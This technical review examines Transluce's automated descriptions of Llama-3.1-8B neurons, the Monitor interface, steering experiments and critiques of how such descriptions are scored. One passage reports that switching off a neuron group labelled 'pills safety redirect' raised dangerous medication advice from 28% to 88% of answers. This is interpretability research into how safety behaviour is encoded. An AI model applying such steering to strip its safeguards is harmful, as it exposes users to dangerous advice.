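Transluce paid for GPT-4o-mini to process 50.8 billion tokens of prompts and write 0.6 billion tokens. With 25 candidates for each of the 917,504 descriptions, that is about 2,200 input tokens and 26 output tokens per candidate. Each candidate cost less than a tenth of a cent, including scoring. These figures exclude the search for exemplars, the training of the simulators and explainers, and salaries.

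At 3.6 minutes per description, the human expert would need about 55,000 hours to do the same job, or more than 26 years of full-time work. The automated descriptions would be the only practical way to cover the whole model even if they were slightly worse than the expert's.

### Monitor

Transluce built the database partly for Monitor, an interface it described in a companion report. When a user enters a prompt, Monitor lists neurons that were active while the Llama model processed it, with their descriptions. Since a list of hundreds of neurons is hard to read, an "AI linter" sorts them into groups. The user can also search for neurons by topic and change the activations of a whole group, for example switching the group off to see whether the model's answer changes.

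Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, describe how the grouping works:

1. GPT-4o-mini shortens each neuron's description.
2. An embedding model turns the short version into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm puts sufficiently similar descriptions into one group.
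4. GPT-4o-mini writes a title for each group and rates how closely its members are related.

A group's title is a summary of shortened descriptions, and no step compares it with any neuron's activations. The grouping also relies on what the descriptions have in common, which may differ from what the neurons do together.

Dasdan and colleagues ran 54 moral questions through Transluce's tools. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. In variants of the trolley problem, where the model has to choose between one life and five, the first such neuron was typically third in the list, compared with ninth for other dilemmas and role-play. Many prominent titles repeated the setting of the question. Dasdan and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model pays more attention to the setting than to the ethics, because a neuron high in the list may have no effect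 on the answer, and neurons without an ethical label may do the moral reasoning.

Choi and colleagues found a similar problem in their own trials, where some neurons labelled as biblical were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They suggest that such a neuron may be misfiring because the model stores several concepts in it, in which case Monitor has found a possible source of errors. But the label may just be incomplete, and we can't tell which from the description alone. They concluded from these trials that steering needs descriptions that also predict when a neuron is inactive.

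The Llama model's well-known mistake of calling 9.11 bigger than 9.8 shows how hard it can be to trace an error to neurons. A list of active neurons might suggest that the model is processing the numbers as Bible verses, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, traced the mistake to attention. The model nearly always got the question wrong in its chat format and right in a simpler one. Adjusting eight suspect MLP neurons did not help, but copying the attention output of layer 10 from a correct run into a faulty one fixed the answer. Transluce's database covers only MLP neurons, so it would not directly show a cause in attention.

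Sandoval's evidence is weak, however. Sandoval gives one wording as the working prompt in the appendix but reports in the main text that it fails. Only two of five pairs of numbers clearly produced the mistake, and the repair worked on one of those two.

A study by Transluce and Stanford researchers, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. The researchers asked the Llama model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the answer, found 257 important ones, and used Transluce's descriptions to pick out 23 of these by hand. The 23 neurons fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of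 another state.

They also scaled a single neuron, described as responding to "is" in sentences about state capitals, on 50 questions about capitals. For most questions, they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The 2023 audit had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL with such a predictable effect, but the Transluce researchers had first selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. The descriptions helped them make sense of that selection, and the other 234 neurons remained unexplained.

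In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues automated the grouping and labelling, and tested the results on a prompt that got the model to give dangerous advice about pills in 28% of its answers. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as its label suggests. Switching off another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", eliminated the dangerous answers, although its label suggests that this should also have made the model less safe.

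## Tests and criticism from 2025 and 2026

Transluce scored its descriptions only with simulators. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested them without a simulator on 2,560 neurons, 80 from each of the Llama model's 32 layers. One test measured whether a description predicts what activates a neuron, and the other measured whether it predicts what the neuron makes the model write.

### Inputs and outputs

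For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The researchers ran all ten through the Llama model and recorded the neuron's highest activation in each. A description passed if the average was higher for the first five than for the other five. An uninformative description would pass about half the time.

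For the output test, they held the neuron at an extreme activation while the model continued openings such as "I think". Three openings and four activation levels gave 12 short texts. They did the same with two other units chosen at random, which gave two more sets of 12. A judge model then read the description and tried to pick out the set that came from the described neuron. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

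Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared Transluce's descriptions (MaxAct++) with three simpler kinds by GPT-4o-mini: ordinary MaxAct descriptions and two kinds that use no exemplars. One of these, VocabProj, computes

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the list of numbers that the neuron adds to the model's running total when it fires, and W_U is the matrix that turns the final total into a score for each possible next token. Each entry of w estimates how much the neuron promotes or suppresses one token. GPT-4o-mini describes the neuron from the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange instead measures the effect by amplifying the neuron on 32 random prompts and listing the tokens whose scores change most.

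| Description | Input test (chance 50%) | Output test (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| MaxAct++ (Transluce) | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| MaxAct, VocabProj and TokenChange joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% |

Transluce's descriptions were the best guide to the inputs that activate a neuron. They failed on 10.2% of neurons, compared with 14.4% for MaxAct, so Transluce's extra work helps on a test that it was not designed around. The pass mark is low. One strongly activating sentence out of five can raise the average enough to pass, even if the neuron stays inactive on the other four. The 89.8% pass rate is therefore not a precision, and is not comparable to the 64% precision that Huang and colleagues measured for OpenAI's best explanations.

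Transluce's descriptions beat guessing by less than six percentage points on the output test. This is unsurprising, because the explainer never received any information about outputs. VocabProj and TokenChange did better but still failed more than half the time, so the test may be hard for neuron descriptions to pass. Success rates were much higher for SAE features in the model's running total, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a single MLP layer changes this total too gradually for one neuron to have a clear effect. They also pushed each neuron in both directions, which may be unfair to descriptions that cover only one polarity.

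The text that activates a feature can differ a lot from the text the model writes when that feature is amplified. One feature in the paper activates on text about business competition and, when amplified, makes the model write about war. Only the two facts together suggest that the feature is about trade wars and bidding wars. Joining the three simpler descriptions kept most of the strengths of each. The paper has no result for Transluce's description joined with an output-based one, which would probably be the best combination for this model. It would also take little extra compute, since VocabProj needs a single matrix multiplication.

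### What the simulation score rewards

The simulation score pools tokens from top-activating and random texts. A simulator can therefore get part of its score by distinguishing the top-activating texts from the random ones, without identifying the active tokens within them. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how much this adds to the score on 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons.

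OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating texts before the random ones. Chen predicted "active" for every token in the first five texts and "inactive" for the rest. This rule uses neither the explanation nor the words of the text, yet it scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 couldn't have used the same shortcut because it did not know the order of the texts. Chen also chose the rule after looking at the data. Still, a score of 0.16 on this data is weak evidence that a simulator can tell which tokens activate a neuron.

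Chen did not test Transluce's data, but a toy version of its scoring set gives an idea of what the rule could score there. Take 20 top texts and five random ones, each 65 tokens long. Suppose the neuron is silent on the random texts and equally active on a share q of the tokens in the top texts. The rule then scores

r = √[ 0.2q / (1 − 0.8q) ]

With one active token in each top text, q is 1/65 and the score is about 0.06. With half the tokens active, it is about 0.41. About three-quarters of the tokens would have to be active for the rule to reach 0.61, the average for Transluce's descriptions in the human comparison. The shortcut therefore barely helps for a neuron that fires on single words, but it can matter for one that stays active through long passages. OpenAI's mix of half top and half random texts is more vulnerable to this shortcut. With that mix, both constants in the formula become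 0.5, and the score is about 0.09 with one active token and 0.58 with half the tokens active.

A score can be too high without changing which description is chosen, because all 25 candidates for a neuron are scored on the same texts and an advantage they all share doesn't affect their order. Comparisons between neurons are less reliable, since a vague description may score well simply because its neuron is active throughout the top texts. Chen checked for wrong rankings in only one setting, with 49 SAE features, a single scorer and a different shortcut, which relied on where the strongest activation falls in an excerpt. The features ranked similarly with and without that shortcut, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but the sample was too small to rule out some reordering.

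Explanations do affect the score. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.197 on the 400 neurons, and 0.017 when Chen shuffled the explanations between neurons. The same check would be useful for Transluce's fine-tuned simulator, because a trained scorer can learn to guess activations from the text alone. A small model that Chen trained to predict the activations of SAE features scored 0.526, and a version trained without explanations still scored 0.438. Part of that score came from excerpts with the strongest activation in the middle. Transluce's texts should not contain this clue, because nobody cropped them around the peak.

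### Descriptions that are too broad

A bias towards broad descriptions can change which candidate wins, unlike an advantage that all candidates share. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics for biases of this kind in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. If a neuron fires on dogs and cats, a sound metric should score "pets" above both "dogs", which is too narrow, and "animals", which is too broad. But recall gives "animals" a perfect score, and precision gives one to "dogs".

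The researchers imitated both mistakes by altering the labels that marked which inputs fit the correct concept. In one test they deleted half of these labels at random. In the other they added about as many wrong labels as there were right ones. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

Correlation passed easily when computed over a random sample of inputs. It also separated correct from incorrect explanations better than any other metric for neurons whose function was known. But with 25 top-activating inputs and 25 random ones, the wrong extra labels lowered the score for only 60% of real neurons. Most neurons fire on few inputs, so the wrong labels were also rare and seldom appeared among the 25 random inputs. This is a general form of the "year 2000 and 2001" problem from the 2023 audit. Transluce's set of 20 top texts and five random ones should be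 even worse at detecting overly broad descriptions.

The input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues has the opposite bias. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, a test that generates new texts from a description can't find the cases the description leaves out, so it favours narrow descriptions. Transluce's descriptions also beat MaxAct on that test, so a bias towards breadth probably doesn't explain much of their advantage.

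### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a number for every token, which takes a lot of compute. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less because they need only a yes or no for each text. In detection, a judge model reads a description and decides which texts contain tokens that activate the unit. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores, and many researchers use them to evaluate descriptions of SAE features.

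These tests also have shortcuts. For one GPT-2 SAE, Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests in which the active examples are 17-token excerpts, nearly always with the strongest activation on the middle token. In the inactive examples, that token is almost never marked. Chen answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked and reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples) of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, but a rule that only counted marks, which depended less on the reconstruction, reached 96.9%. The language models showed no sign of following the middle-token rule in the few cases where it was wrong. They may have judged the descriptions properly, but their scores alone can't show this.

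The tests that need fewer resources do not solve the problem of breadth either. Balanced accuracy failed Oikarinen and colleagues' test with extra labels, and so did correlation when measured on a mix of top-activating and random inputs.

Even a correct description may have little to do with anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, which can't do anything useful with language. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. Features from the trained and random versions of the largest model received similar scores, while the gap was wider in small models.

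The random models' features mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe accurately because even a random network gives the same token similar activations each time it occurs. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, but the fuzzing scores did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any trained model with a random one and measuring how abstract its features are.

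The study did not test MLP neurons or simulation scores, but Transluce's scores have the same limitation in principle. A high score means that a pattern is predictable, and the pattern may be one of spelling. For example, the best description of the "ab" neuron, a list of word fragments, scored slightly higher than the best description of the reinforcement-learning neuron.

### One description per neuron

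Every description in Transluce's database depends on which texts the team searched. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found an extreme example of this problem in Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, where some SAE features were "dead", meaning that no text in Neuronpedia's data activated them. The researchers wrote new prompts using the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses, and these prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. A search on a Llama neuron always returns exemplars, because some text always produces the most extreme activation, but it can still miss the kind of text that matters most.

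Top exemplars also leave out weaker activations, as Choi and colleagues acknowledged. Some other methods include examples from lower in the activation range, which gives the explainer more varied evidence but makes a short description harder to write.

Liu and colleagues give each neuron several descriptions instead. In their system, NeuronScope, GPT-4o first describes the exemplars broadly and splits that description into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, and GPT-4o revises one description for each group in up to five rounds. In four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the system produced an average of 4.5 to 5.5 descriptions per neuron. Revision raised the average score by about 0.05 in each layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5.

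These numbers may not reflect how many meanings a typical neuron has. Liu and colleagues chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well respond to more things than most. The count also depends on how GPT-4o splits up its own sentences. For one neuron, a description written with Transluce's method lists American cities such as Corvallis and Auburn, often mentioned with a university. NeuronScope replaced it with three descriptions, which cover the word "Rolla" (another such city), towns known for an institution or event, and populated places anywhere in the world. The third includes nearly everything in the other two, so the descriptions differ in generality and aren't three unrelated meanings. Another neuron received six final descriptions, one of which mentions double braces. These are probably the markers from the prompt, a mistake that also appeared in one of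 Transluce's rejected candidates.

The paper compares NeuronScope with Transluce's method only through examples like these, without scores. This comparison doesn't establish that several descriptions predict a polysemantic neuron's activations better than one, though they may well do so.

Arora and colleagues partly answer the objection that neurons are the wrong unit altogether. If a model spread each concept over many neurons, a task should involve far more neurons than SAE features. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model must choose between "have" and "has". They ranked units by their estimated contribution to the choice and set all but the top ones to their average activation. They then did the same to only the top units.

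About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb with only about 200 neurons intact, and lost nearly all of it when the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with their averages. Circuits built from SAE features were about the same size. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP layer's combined output, which mixes the activations of individual neurons. Arora and colleagues found that using that output made circuits about 100 times larger. A better method of estimating contributions closed the rest of the gap.

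Small circuits are convenient, but a neuron in one may still serve unrelated functions in other texts. The experiment on verbs did not use Transluce's descriptions, which appeared only in case studies such as the one on state capitals. Grouping neurons by description in that study took some interpretation. For instance, the researchers put a neuron that responds mainly to Houston into the "Dallas" group. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Arora and colleagues say their approach still needs better automatic descriptions, among other things, because a full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

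### Explainers that read activations

Li and colleagues at Transluce and MIT trained explainers that work without exemplars. They insert an SAE feature's direction, a list of numbers, into the explainer's prompt in place of a word. They then ask what kind of input activates the feature and fine-tune the explainer to answer with Neuronpedia's existing description. After training, the explainer can describe a new feature without searching a large corpus.

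Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features. On 1,550 features held out of training, the trained model's descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.451, slightly above the 0.433 for Neuronpedia's descriptions. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in Neuronpedia's descriptions, which the trained model does not always repeat. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored only 0.337, so the model was doing more than looking up similar features. With only 0.8% of the training features, it reached 80% of its final simulation score.

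Li and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own activations. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another family, scored 0.406 after the same training. However, the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. So did a much larger Llama model, once the researchers had trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations. Performance therefore seems to depend on how similar the models' activations are, and the researchers themselves found that greater similarity correlated with better explanations.

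It is unclear whether such explainers can match descriptions selected by Transluce's method. Neuronpedia's descriptions are ordinary summaries of top exemplars, without best-of-25 selection. An explainer trained on them learns from exemplars indirectly, and is not trained to mention a feature's outputs or weaker activations if the descriptions leave them out. All the features in this experiment came from the model's residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. In early attempts with features from other parts of the model, the explainers reproduced the descriptions poorly. Li and colleagues suspect that the method works only when a feature comes from the same kind of location as the one where they insert it, which would exclude MLP neurons.
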